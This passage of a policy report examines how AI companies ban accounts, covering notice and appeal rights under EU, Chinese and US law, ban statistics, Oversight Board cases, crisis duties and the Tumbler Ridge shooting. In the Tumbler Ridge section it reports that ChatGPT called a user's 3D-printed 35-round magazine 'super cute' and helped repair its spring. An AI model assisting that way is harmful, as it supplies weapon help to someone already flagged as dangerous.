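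These duties could still affect bans indirectly. A very large service must consider how its terms, and how it enforces them, influence the risks it has to assess. If OpenAI's systems kept suspending people who write about suicide, an auditor could reasonably ask whether the suspensions made those users safer. Very large services must also publish a short summary of their terms that includes the remedies available. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat as well as the search, because the Act covers risks from "related systems", but they treat this as an open question.

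Reports differ on when the extra duties begin. They start four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, but the Commission's announcement doesn't include the notification date. Counting from 31 August would put the start at the very end of December 2026. The Commission gives January 2027, as do Vermeulen and Lemoine, so this report uses that date. The delay applies only to the duties reserved for very large services. The rest of the Act has applied generally since February 2024, so OpenAI can't cite the designation to delay giving anyone the reasons Article 17 requires.

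### When a program makes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may give a chatbot user something closer to an appeal. People generally have a right not to be subject to decisions that a program makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for its contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

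Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Closing one chat is surely too minor to qualify. Closing an account that a freelancer uses for all her work might well qualify, whether ChatGPT is a platform or a search engine. Unlike Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, Article 22 could also help someone whom a program bans because of a VPN or a payment card.

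A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but that person's involvement must be meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An AI company whose reviewers almost always follow the classifier could face the same argument.

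Article 22 is stricter about health data. A company generally can't base such an automated decision on it unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A program that marks someone as probably manic is very likely producing health data. So a company that automatically suspended European users based on that score would have a serious legal problem, even if it meant well. But someone with bipolar disorder who asks in advance for a nightly lock can consent to it while they are well.

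The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for gig workers. It covers companies, such as delivery apps, that organise people's work through automated systems. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

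The directive protects a courier's account with a delivery app, but not her account with the chatbot that writes her invoices. It might cover people who do paid work for AI companies through an app, such as rating a model's answers, if the app organises their work in the way the directive describes. For everyone else, it is a useful example because it shows that lawmakers were willing to require a human to make the decision, not just hear the appeal, where an account is someone's livelihood. An AI company could apply the same standard to business accounts and paying professionals without waiting for a law.

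### China's rules for companion services

China has written rules for AI services that people may become attached to. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which five state agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that provide sustained emotional interaction by simulating a human personality. They clearly cover companion apps, but probably not coding assistants.

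The Measures set requirements for notice of termination, appeal channels and data copying. Providers must also respond when a user appears to be at risk, and may not induce emotional dependence or offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. A user in China may therefore have a claim to warning and a copy of their chats because of the kind of service they use, without having to show that they lost money or that the provider dominates the market.

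A duty to give notice is weak if the provider can decide that three days is enough. The Measures didn't prescribe a single way to withdraw a service, and Yuan and colleagues found that several companies that retired companions differed in how much notice they gave and in whether users could still reach their old chats.

Basing protection on the type of service also leaves out some users who depend on the service. A lonely man who talks to a companion app is covered, but a blind man who uses a general-purpose assistant to read his letters may not be, even though losing his account could harm him more.

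## Notice and appeal in practice

Outside Europe, few banned users can use the law to make a provider explain the ban. The emails and forms that the provider has set up mostly determine what users learn and whether anyone reviews their case.

### What a banned user receives

A banned Claude user who logs in sees a screen with an appeal form and options to export their data or delete the account. Anthropic handles disputed warnings separately, by email.

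Users must be logged in to use Anthropic's appeal form. This ties each appeal to the right account and stops strangers from meddling, but it shuts out anyone who has lost access to the email address they log in with. Anthropic also tells users that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch, but doesn't give a date by which to expect one.

OpenAI offers appeals through an emailed link, a web form and, for people who never got an email, the chat in its Help Centre. OpenAI asks anyone who appeals for their user ID and organisation ID, any context that explains how they used the service, and details of any card charges they don't recognise. A person who can no longer log in may not know either ID.

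OpenAI's help page lists the possible grounds for deactivation, but a banned user can't learn from it which one applied to them. When users report getting a reason, it tends to be a category, such as "Cyber Abuse," which OpenAI cited to both tanwe and the owner of the Samsung television.

Google promises in its contract to tell Gemini users why it cut them off when notice is reasonably possible. It normally disables only the service that the person misused, so they can still read the notice in Gmail, which they couldn't do if Google had closed their whole account. The Antigravity subscribers who complained on Google's forum were told that they had broken the terms of service, but two were still waiting for an answer days after they appealed.

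The best notice any of the three companies gives is for age verification, not misuse. OpenAI gives customers in Italy 60 days to verify their age, then disables the account until they do. Customers know the reason, the deadline and the remedy, and can regain access without having to persuade anyone. OpenAI can wait this long because leaving an account unverified for two more months usually does little harm.

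### The ChatGPT complaints of November 2026

On November 7, 2026, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that their account had stopped working that day. They saw the error code "account_deactivated" but had received no warning or email. *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes this among several complaints. The subscriber belonged to OpenAI's access programme for security work and protected the account with a physical security key. They guessed that OpenAI had objected to their use of VPN servers in several regions.

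A second Pro subscriber said on Reddit that OpenAI did give a reason, which was a suspected connection with another account it had already closed. The subscriber denied ever having a second account and said OpenAI rejected their appeal about an hour after they sent it. Someone else lost notes and diaries when an appeal failed. Most of the people in EconoTimes' report also said they got no email and learned of the closure from the login screen.

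These are the users' own versions, and people who have broken a rule have a reason to deny it. Some details are also doubtful. For example, one user complained of losing a Pro account after five years, when ChatGPT was less than four years old. 凤凰网 found no proof that the cases belonged to a single wave of bans, or that OpenAI had made a mistake in any of them.

OpenAI's support account replied to the first subscriber on the forum but gave no reason for the ban. It said it couldn't handle the appeal in public because the case involved details of a particular account, and pointed to the email link, the form and the Help Centre. OpenAI was reasonable not to discuss one person's account publicly, but it could have said whether it had started enforcing some rule more strictly. By the evening of November 8, it had not published an announcement or the number of accounts banned, according to 每日经济新闻's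 *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026).

Users guessed at the reasons for the bans. 机器之心 lists several theories, including a crackdown on people who resell API credit and a removal of accounts to free computing power before a new model. Some joked that a manager newly hired from Anthropic had brought her old employer's banning habits. An honest subscriber couldn't tell from any of this whether to give up a VPN, take a relative's card off the account or just wait.

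The one-hour rejection looks bad but doesn't prove that nobody read the appeal, since a person can read a few paragraphs and check a record in ten minutes. Whether the reviewer looked at anything new matters more than the speed. If the subscriber wrote "I have never had another account" and the reviewer saw only the match that had triggered the ban, the appeal was almost certain to fail, however long the review took.

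### Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes ban totals every six months. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below come from the company's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
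| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals rose about 25-fold. Banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, but their appeals were roughly three times as likely to succeed.

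The totals fit several explanations. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, hired better reviewers, or told reviewers to give first offenders another chance. One bad rule could also have locked out thousands of people whom Anthropic then restored together, as it restored more than 60 accounts at Belo.

Anthropic's description of the bans has also changed. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on which countries it serves. The later totals may therefore include bans that the earlier ones left out, such as those for signing up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

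Anthropic also doesn't break down the total by reason. Child abuse can explain only a small share of the bans, since the company made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about one for every 750 bans. The rest could be mostly scammers opening accounts in bulk or mostly ordinary people using VPNs, which would be much more worrying.

### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

It is tempting to conclude from the last row that Anthropic gets about 10.6% of its bans wrong, or else only 0.37%. Neither figure is the error rate. Suppose for simplicity that reviewers never reverse a correct ban. Let *e* be the share of bans that are wrong, *a* the share of wronged users who appeal, and *r* the share of their appeals that succeed. The share of all bans that the company reverses is then

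*e* × *a* × *r*

Anthropic's totals give this product, which is 0.37%, but not *a* or *r*. Two invented situations produce exactly the same totals for the first half of 2026:

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 60,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Wronged users who appeal | 42,000 (70%) | 84,000 (4%) |
| Wronged users who win | 42,000 (all) | 42,000 (half) |
| Other users who appeal and lose | 356,000 | 314,000 |
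| Overturn rate | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| True error rate | 0.5% | 18% |

As a measure of error, the overturn rate is about twenty times too high in the first case and much too low in the second, because it depends on who appeals. An innocent person may never find the form, may open a new account instead, or may decide that a free account isn't worth an argument. A scammer may appeal every time because he has nothing to lose by it. The US Supreme Court had the same difficulty with reversal rates in Mathews v. Eldridge, a case about disability benefits.

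The true figure could be lower than even 0.37%, because reviewers sometimes reverse correct bans, perhaps because a guilty user tells a convincing story or the company is lenient.

A random audit would give a far better estimate of how many bans are wrong. The company would pick, say, 1,000 bans at random and give the full record of each to experienced reviewers who don't know the classifier's score. If the reviewers found that 40 of the bans were wrong, the error rate would be about 4%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Across 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 320,000 to 590,000 wrongly banned users.

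The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of bans, so the company can review about the same number of cases as it grows. At half an hour per case, 1,000 cases would take one person about three months. The company should draw a separate sample for each ground, because a single sample might contain 900 cases of fake accounts and two of planned violence. It should also copy each record at the time of the ban, since Anthropic lets banned users delete their accounts, which could erase the evidence.

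Auditors can make mistakes too, especially if they see only what the first reviewer saw. They could write to a few dozen users in the sample and ask for their side. A second auditor could read some of the same cases, and frequent disagreement would suggest that the rule itself is unclear. The company could also audit a sample of accounts it did not ban to estimate how many violators it misses.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

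Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about individual posts. Users have complained to the Board about lost accounts since it began taking cases in 2020, but it had no power to review bans. On June 4, 2026, the Board decided its first ban case, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), as a pilot.

The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a woman journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third called her a whore. She said the man behind it had a history of violence and was also stalking her offline. She complained to people she knew at Meta. After her first complaint, Meta removed only the post with the insult. After the second, it found the bullseye posts and permanently banned the account.

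Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that the company referred the case because it had difficulty balancing safety, free expression and dignity. The Board agreed with the ban. It found the threats credible and saw no public interest in the posts. The user had also ignored repeated penalties, as Meta had restricted his account ten times in the year before the ban, seven of them for 30 days.

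The Board was much less happy with how Meta had reached that outcome. Someone without friends at the company would have had no one to ask for help. The Board also thought the delay was unfair to the man, because quicker penalties might have taught him where the limits were. The ten restrictions had only stopped him from broadcasting live, which is an odd penalty for threatening somebody in a photograph. Instagram had no penalty between that and a permanent ban. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a time, or suspending it for a longer fixed period if there are mitigating circumstances.

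Meta's published rules set the threshold for a 30-day posting restriction at five strikes on one page and ten on another. In the most serious cases, where a single violation can end an account, reviewers had little guidance beyond phrases such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board worried that two reviewers could reach opposite results from the same facts.

The Board received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who had lost accounts. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation. Some had opened a second account to pay for Meta's support service, got no useful help, and then lost that account too because banned users may not open new ones. These commenters are not a random sample, and the Board calls much of this evidence anecdotal. But McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows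 Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. At that scale, an error rate of one in 10,000 would still wrong hundreds of thousands of people.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta and instead set out good practices for the whole industry. A platform should publish the thresholds for each penalty and tell users which rule they broke, what part automation played, and whether a government asked for the ban. Users should have a page showing their past violations and pending appeals, and should keep access to it after a ban. Appeals should let users explain themselves in writing, and the company shouldn't just run the same facts through the same program again. The company's public reports should separate bans for a single grave violation from bans for accumulated strikes, and should name the rules involved.

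An AI company could adopt nearly all of this. Anthropic, for example, could add the reason for the ban and the status of the appeal to the login screen that banned users already see. Publishing thresholds is harder, because a scammer who knows that the third violation brings a ban may commit two on each account. Published thresholds should therefore cover only misuse that the company is willing to punish in stages.

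The Board also wants platforms to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. This is far narrower than sharing a general list of banned users, but a company that reverses a ban on one of these accounts should still have to tell every company it warned.

SMEX, a digital rights group active in Lebanon and the surrounding region, welcomed the decision and urged Meta to go further by allowing appeals against every kind of penalty and stopping reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions, as the Board had recommended in an earlier case. Meta had promised in January to carry out whatever the Board decided. The Board left the ban in place and made no formal demands, so the promise committed Meta to very little.

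Meta has since referred another ban to the Oversight Board, which announced the case on December 2 in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The user had posted nothing to the Instagram account except a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, and the account's name contained a racial slur. The Board will consider how much a company may infer about a user's intentions from a profile alone. AI companies face a similar question when a single prompt sets off a classifier. The user never appealed, so if the ban was a mistake, Meta's overturn rate would not reflect it.

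### Whether explanations change behaviour

Giving a reason helps innocent users by showing them what to contest. Companies might be more willing to give reasons if doing so also made guilty users behave better. Researchers have tested related ideas on social platforms, with fairly encouraging results.

J. Nathan Matias ran an experiment on a large science forum on Reddit (*Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms in 2,190 Online Science Discussions*, 2019). Randomly chosen discussions had the forum's rules pinned at the top. In those discussions, newcomers were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and more newcomers took part.

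The evidence for explaining a decision after the event is weaker. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots seemed to work about as well as those from people, so a company with millions of users may be able to automate them. But moderators chose who got an explanation. They may have mainly chosen people who seemed to have made an honest mistake, and those people might have improved anyway.

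Warnings can modestly reduce hateful language among people who use it, and they take almost no resources to send. In *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues told a random selection of Twitter users who followed recently suspended accounts that they could be suspended too. The warnings cut the share of hateful tweets by up to about 10% over the following week, and the most politely worded ones may have cut it further.

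None of these experiments involved banning anyone, and a banned user can't break the rules again from a closed account, so the findings support explaining warnings and suspensions more than explaining permanent bans. The findings are also about people who might not have known a forum's rules or had got carried away. They may apply less to someone like a romance scammer, who already knows that fraud is forbidden.

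An AI company could test whether showing users the conversation that led to a warning affects whether they break the rule again. It could randomly choose half of the users it warns to see only the name of the rule, and show the other half the conversation too. Six weeks later, it could compare how many in each group had broken the rule again.

### Whether reasons help attackers

The main argument for putting little detail in notices is that attackers read them too. If OpenAI tells a reseller that it closed 40 accounts because they shared a payment card, he will buy more cards. Each further detail makes the detector easier to evade, and people with the money and patience to try again gain the most.

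The argument is sound, but companies tend to apply it too broadly. A professional can already learn a lot from bans by running ten accounts, changing one thing on each, and seeing which survive. An honest user with only one account can't run such experiments, so withholding the reason for a ban hurts them far more than it hurts the professional. Explaining the ban would still save the professional some time, which is a good reason to withhold some details but not all of them.

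The company can usually name the rule and the conversation while withholding the signal, meaning the phrase, card or pattern of logins that its system detected. This works badly when the signal is the only evidence. The Pro subscriber whom OpenAI connected with a closed account had no conversation to explain. Perhaps they had bought a used laptop from someone OpenAI had banned, or had once paid for a flatmate's subscription, but they wouldn't know to mention it. OpenAI could use its appeal form to ask every user the same questions, such as whether they have bought a second-hand device, shared a card or worked from a public network. The form would then reveal little about which signal counted in a given case, and a reviewer could compare the answers with the hidden record.

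A company is sometimes right to withhold all details temporarily. If it is still tracing a fraud ring, or the police have asked it not to alert a suspect, even naming the rule may reveal too much. It should then set a date for someone to decide again whether to withhold them. European law also lets companies skip the explanation for bulk commercial deception, such as spam from 5,000 accounts, where writing to each account would waste time.

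### Appeals or audits

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks that people who want fairer moderation pay too much attention to individual appeals. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she criticises the habit of treating a platform like a court that decides one case after another. Most of what happens to users follows from earlier choices about how to build a detector, which mistakes to tolerate and where to assign reviewers. An appeal comes after those choices and usually doesn't change them. Douek wants regulators to look at the system itself, for example by requiring companies to plan and audit their enforcement and to separate the people who enforce the rules from those who look after the business.

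Her argument is strong on the numbers. Suppose a faulty detector wrongly bans 20,000 people in half a year and a tenth of them appeal. A perfect appeals team would reinstate 2,000. Making the detector a fifth less likely to flag innocent people would spare 4,000, including many who would never have appealed. When OpenAI wrongly suspended a batch of accounts in June 2026, it restored them by fixing a fault, which was much faster than having every user file an appeal.

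Appeals also don't help people whom the company failed to protect. The Instagram user with the bullseye could appeal his ban, but the journalist could not appeal Meta's failure to act on the threats. An audit of reports that reviewers dismissed or never reached might have found the threats.

An audit that finds a 4% error rate doesn't restore anyone's account. Someone who has lost three years of work needs a decision about their own account, even if the detector is accurate on average. Appeals can also supply facts that an auditor lacks. For example, a user can prove with a receipt that they own the television they are taking apart, which an auditor couldn't confirm from chat logs.

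Companies can also choose what their audits measure. If a company pays the auditor and selects all the records the auditor sees, the auditor may find whatever the company hopes for. It is harder for the company to choose in advance which wronged users will appeal.

A company needs both individual appeals and Douek's systemic approach, and should use each to improve the other. Anthropic's 42,000 reversals would be valuable evidence if someone sorted them by cause. If, for example, 9,000 came from one classifier, the company should tell the classifier's designers that week, then find and restore the people it had banned who never appealed. If a company already offers a basic appeal and can afford only one improvement, Douek's approach will usually help more people.

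### What an adequate notice and appeal contain

An adequate notice can fit in a short email. It should tell the user:

- what they have lost, from when and for how long;
- which rule the company thinks they broke, and in which conversation, upload, payment or login;
- whether a person made the decision or only a program;
- how to get a copy of their data, and what happens to money they have paid;
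- how to appeal, and when to expect an answer.

The company should send the notice before the cut-off unless waiting would let the user do serious harm. It should also show the same text on the login screen, since emails get lost and several people in November first learned of their bans there. If the company has to leave something out for security reasons, it should say so, because an innocent user who doesn't know about the omission may waste the appeal answering the wrong accusation.

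Anyone who can show that an account is theirs should be able to appeal, even if they can't log in. The appeal form should have space for the user's explanation, and the reviewer should be someone who had no part in the ban, can read the whole record, and can reverse the ban. A program can sort the appeals and approve the obvious ones, but when someone could lose a lot, a person should read the appeal before the company rejects it. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in six months would keep about 74 people busy full time. That is a real cost, but a modest one for a company that banned 11.4 million accounts in the same period.

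Speed matters most to people who need the account for work. Two days would be a reasonable target for deciding their appeals, and two weeks an outer limit for everyone else's. The EU also gives delivery apps two weeks to answer a courier. While the appeal is open, the company should keep the user's data and let them export it, apart from illegal material. If it rejects the appeal, it should respond to what the user wrote. For example, if a user explains that the malware was in a job applicant's résumé, the company should address that explanation instead of saying only that it has reviewed the case and its decision stands.

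When an appeal succeeds, the company should restore the user's login, chats and memories, and extend the subscription by the number of days lost. It should also correct the record that led to the ban, or the same classifier may close the account again the next time a résumé mentions exploit development.

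## Help in an emergency, whatever the account's status

Even a good appeal takes a day or two. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has swallowed a bottle of pills, and a minute later the company closes her account over something she typed last week. She needs help immediately, before anyone can review whether the ban was fair.

### What an emergency department owes

In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, largely because some hospitals were turning away people who couldn't pay. It applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare and have an emergency department. *Examination and Treatment for Emergency Medical Conditions and Women in Labor*, the Social Security Administration's text of the law, requires these hospitals to examine anyone who comes to the emergency department and asks for treatment. The examination must be thorough enough to find out whether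 the person has an emergency condition, meaning symptoms so acute that going without immediate care could seriously endanger their health or badly damage an organ. The hospital can't delay the examination to ask about insurance.

If the hospital finds an emergency, it must stabilise the patient as far as its staff and facilities allow, or arrange a proper transfer. A patient is stable when a transfer is unlikely to make their condition materially worse. Discharge counts as a transfer, so a hospital can't avoid the duty by sending the patient home.

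A hospital may transfer an unstable patient only if the patient asks for it in writing after hearing the risks, or if a doctor certifies that the likely benefits of treatment elsewhere outweigh the risks. It must first do what it can for the patient, find a hospital that has room and agrees to take them, send the records, and provide suitable staff and equipment for the journey. A hospital with a specialist unit, such as a burns unit, can't refuse the transfer if it has the capacity.

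A patient dismissed by their own doctor keeps all these rights. Liu (2008) writes in *EMTALA* that they hold regardless of ability to pay, immigration status "or any other characteristic". If a clinic drops a man for threatening the receptionist and he goes to a hospital with a heart attack a month later, the hospital has to treat him.

The duty covers a small area. StatPearls, a medical reference work, says it extends to the hospital's campus within 250 yards and may not cover outpatient clinics. The Congressional Research Service's *EMTALA* (2010) describes a 24-hour clinic in rural Puerto Rico that was the main provider of emergency care in its area. A trial court thought the Act's purpose required the clinic to take everyone, but an appeals court disagreed because the Act covers only hospitals and the clinic wasn't part of one. The duty also ends early, so a hospital that saves someone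 from an overdose doesn't have to provide the months of treatment that might prevent another.

Congress provided no funding in the Act. A hospital can bill the patient afterwards, but if the patient can't pay, the hospital usually bears the cost. A hospital that negligently breaks the rules risks a fine, which the statute set at up to $50,000 per violation, and an injured patient can sue.

### Emergency calls from phones without service

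In an emergency, an AI company is more like a phone company than a hospital, because a chatbot can direct people to medical help but not provide it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, requires mobile networks to carry calls to 911, the emergency number, even from phones with no active service. Someone whose network cut them off over an unpaid bill can still call an ambulance, and the phone company doesn't have to decide whether they deserve it.

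People do abuse this. Dispatchers can't call these phones back, and emergency services complained that many of the calls were pranks or accidents, some from old handsets parents had given children as toys. In 2015 the FCC proposed ending the requirement. Opponents pointed out that some people, including victims of domestic violence, rely on donated phones with no contract, and the requirement stayed in place.

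### What a provider could offer a banned user

The cheapest equivalent is a crisis number on the ban screen, which costs almost nothing and which nobody can misuse. The company should show it to every banned user, so that it doesn't need a classifier to identify who is in danger. Someone who has been typing to a chatbot may not want to speak to a stranger, so the screen should also link to a service they can text. Both should suit the user's country. In February 2026 OpenAI promised the Canadian government that ChatGPT would point people to local helplines when their location is known, and the company could do the same on its login screen.

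A limited crisis conversation would do more. A banned user could open a chat restricted to their immediate safety, with no memory, file uploads or tools, in which the AI tries to put them in touch with a person. This should be affordable. If one in 100 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 had led to such a chat, at ten cents per chat, the company would have spent $11,400. A scammer would have little use for it, though someone who enjoys breaking safeguards might treat it as a challenge.

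The bigger risk is that the chatbot handles the crisis badly. Safeguards are harder to maintain in long chats, so a crisis chat should be short and aim to hand the person over to human help, not keep them company. A company that can't make its model reliable at this should connect the user directly to a human service.

Delaying the ban is the option closest to stabilising a patient, but also the easiest to abuse. If typing "I want to die" postponed every ban, scammers would paste it into all their accounts. The company can avoid this by closing everything except the conversation in which the crisis came up, and limiting that conversation to the crisis. Scammers then gain nothing by faking a crisis, and the company doesn't have to judge who is sincere. It then seldom has a reason to delay a ban for serious misuse. But when the company limits an account for the user's own good, waiting a day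 puts no one else at risk, so it should wait if the user seems to be in danger that night.

Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a chat when someone may be in imminent danger, but that instruction covers only the model. It does little for the woman who took the pills if the company closes her account while Claude is urging her to call an ambulance. A company that thinks its model shouldn't end a chat with someone in danger should check for the same danger before it bans a user.

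### What the crisis laws require

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, but not customer service bots. A company can't offer one without a protocol to stop it from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, tell the state each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Since November 2025, New York has also required AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and its attorney general enforces the rule.

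Canada's government proposed a stricter duty in June 2026 in the *Safe Social Media Act* (Bill C-34). If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt themselves or seriously injure someone else, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct them to a suitable crisis service. That service would have to be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human being.

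None of these laws clearly covers someone who is already banned. The duty in California and New York begins when a user tells the chatbot something, which a banned person can't do. The Canadian bill applies when "a user of the service" expresses the intention "on the service". A court might apply the bill to a banned person who writes in the appeal form that they plan to kill themselves tonight, but that person might no longer be a user, and the form might not be part of the service.

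Companies shouldn't wait for a court to decide. A person in despair over losing an account may well say so in the appeal, which could sit in a queue for a week. A program could check appeals for signs of danger as they arrive, immediately refer those users to a crisis service, and move their cases to the front. A legislature could fix most of this problem with a one-sentence law requiring every ban screen to show a crisis service.

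### Tumbler Ridge

When the danger is to other people, help for the user may not be enough. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

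OpenAI had banned her eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't refer her to the police, because it hadn't found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required.

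The Next Web (2026), following the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Survivors and families have filed at least 37 lawsuits, and some of them claim that executives responsible for public relations overruled the safety team. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer called the claim about the best known of those executives "absolutely false" and denied that public relations had played any part.

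After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but discovered the account only after her name became public. *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (Owen, 2026) summarises a *Mother Jones* article about her chats in September 2025, three months after the ban. According to the article, which relies on unnamed sources, she uploaded a photo of a 3D-printed magazine that she said could hold 35 rounds. ChatGPT called it "super cute" and helped her with a problem in its spring.

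OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for telling the police. It now accepts that someone may be about to commit violence even if they never mention a target, a weapon or a date in the chat. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. Sam Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

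As of December 5, 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI was negligent, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) were still investigating. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the cases because most of the witnesses and much of the evidence about what caused the shooting are in Canada. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a federal judge in California ordered most of the chat logs released by December 8. She held back the conversations about weapons and explosives for now. In her view, a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

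Nobody can be sure that a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting. Officers might have visited, found no crime and left. But they could have asked whether there were guns in the house, which OpenAI had no way of finding out.

### The therapist's duty to protect

American law has dealt with a similar case. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar stopped going to therapy, and in October he killed her.

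Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the Supreme Court of California recognised a duty to protect. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps, depending on the case. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

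A Florida case from 2026 would easily have met that standard. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that he planned to wait for her with flowers in the car park of her gym, and to shoot her and then himself if she wouldn't take him back. OpenAI's system flagged the chats, its staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. He was arrested about six days after the FBI passed the records to the local sheriff. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), his lawyer said that he had never owned a gun. He might never have attacked her, but OpenAI was right to report a threat with a victim, a place and a deadline.

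The Tumbler Ridge case is harder to judge by the same standard. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat against real people, while OpenAI says it saw no imminent plan. The chat logs may show whether the user had mentioned a particular person or school.

A therapist's duty also rests on a relationship with the patient, and OpenAI never agreed to treat anyone. A company has a good excuse for not acting on a chat it has never read, but that excuse is much weaker once a dozen of its staff have read the chat and some think people may die, because nobody else has that information.

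No American statute clearly turns this into a duty to call the police. Huxiu points out that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, allows companies to disclose users' messages in an emergency but doesn't require them to. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI hadn't shown that this law applies to ChatGPT.

Canada's bill wouldn't require a chatbot company to call the police either. The company would have to publish its criteria for notifying them, "if any", and how many times it did so. The government could still add duties through regulations. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, quotes the privacy commissioner as saying that the duty to disclose risks to the authorities is a separate issue from privacy and may require changes to the law.

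### How a ban can hide a danger

After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, it knew less about her than before, and the police still didn't know about her chats. Her second account started without the record that had worried the staff. She could also have gone to another company that had no record of her, or run an open-weight model at home, where no company would see her chats.

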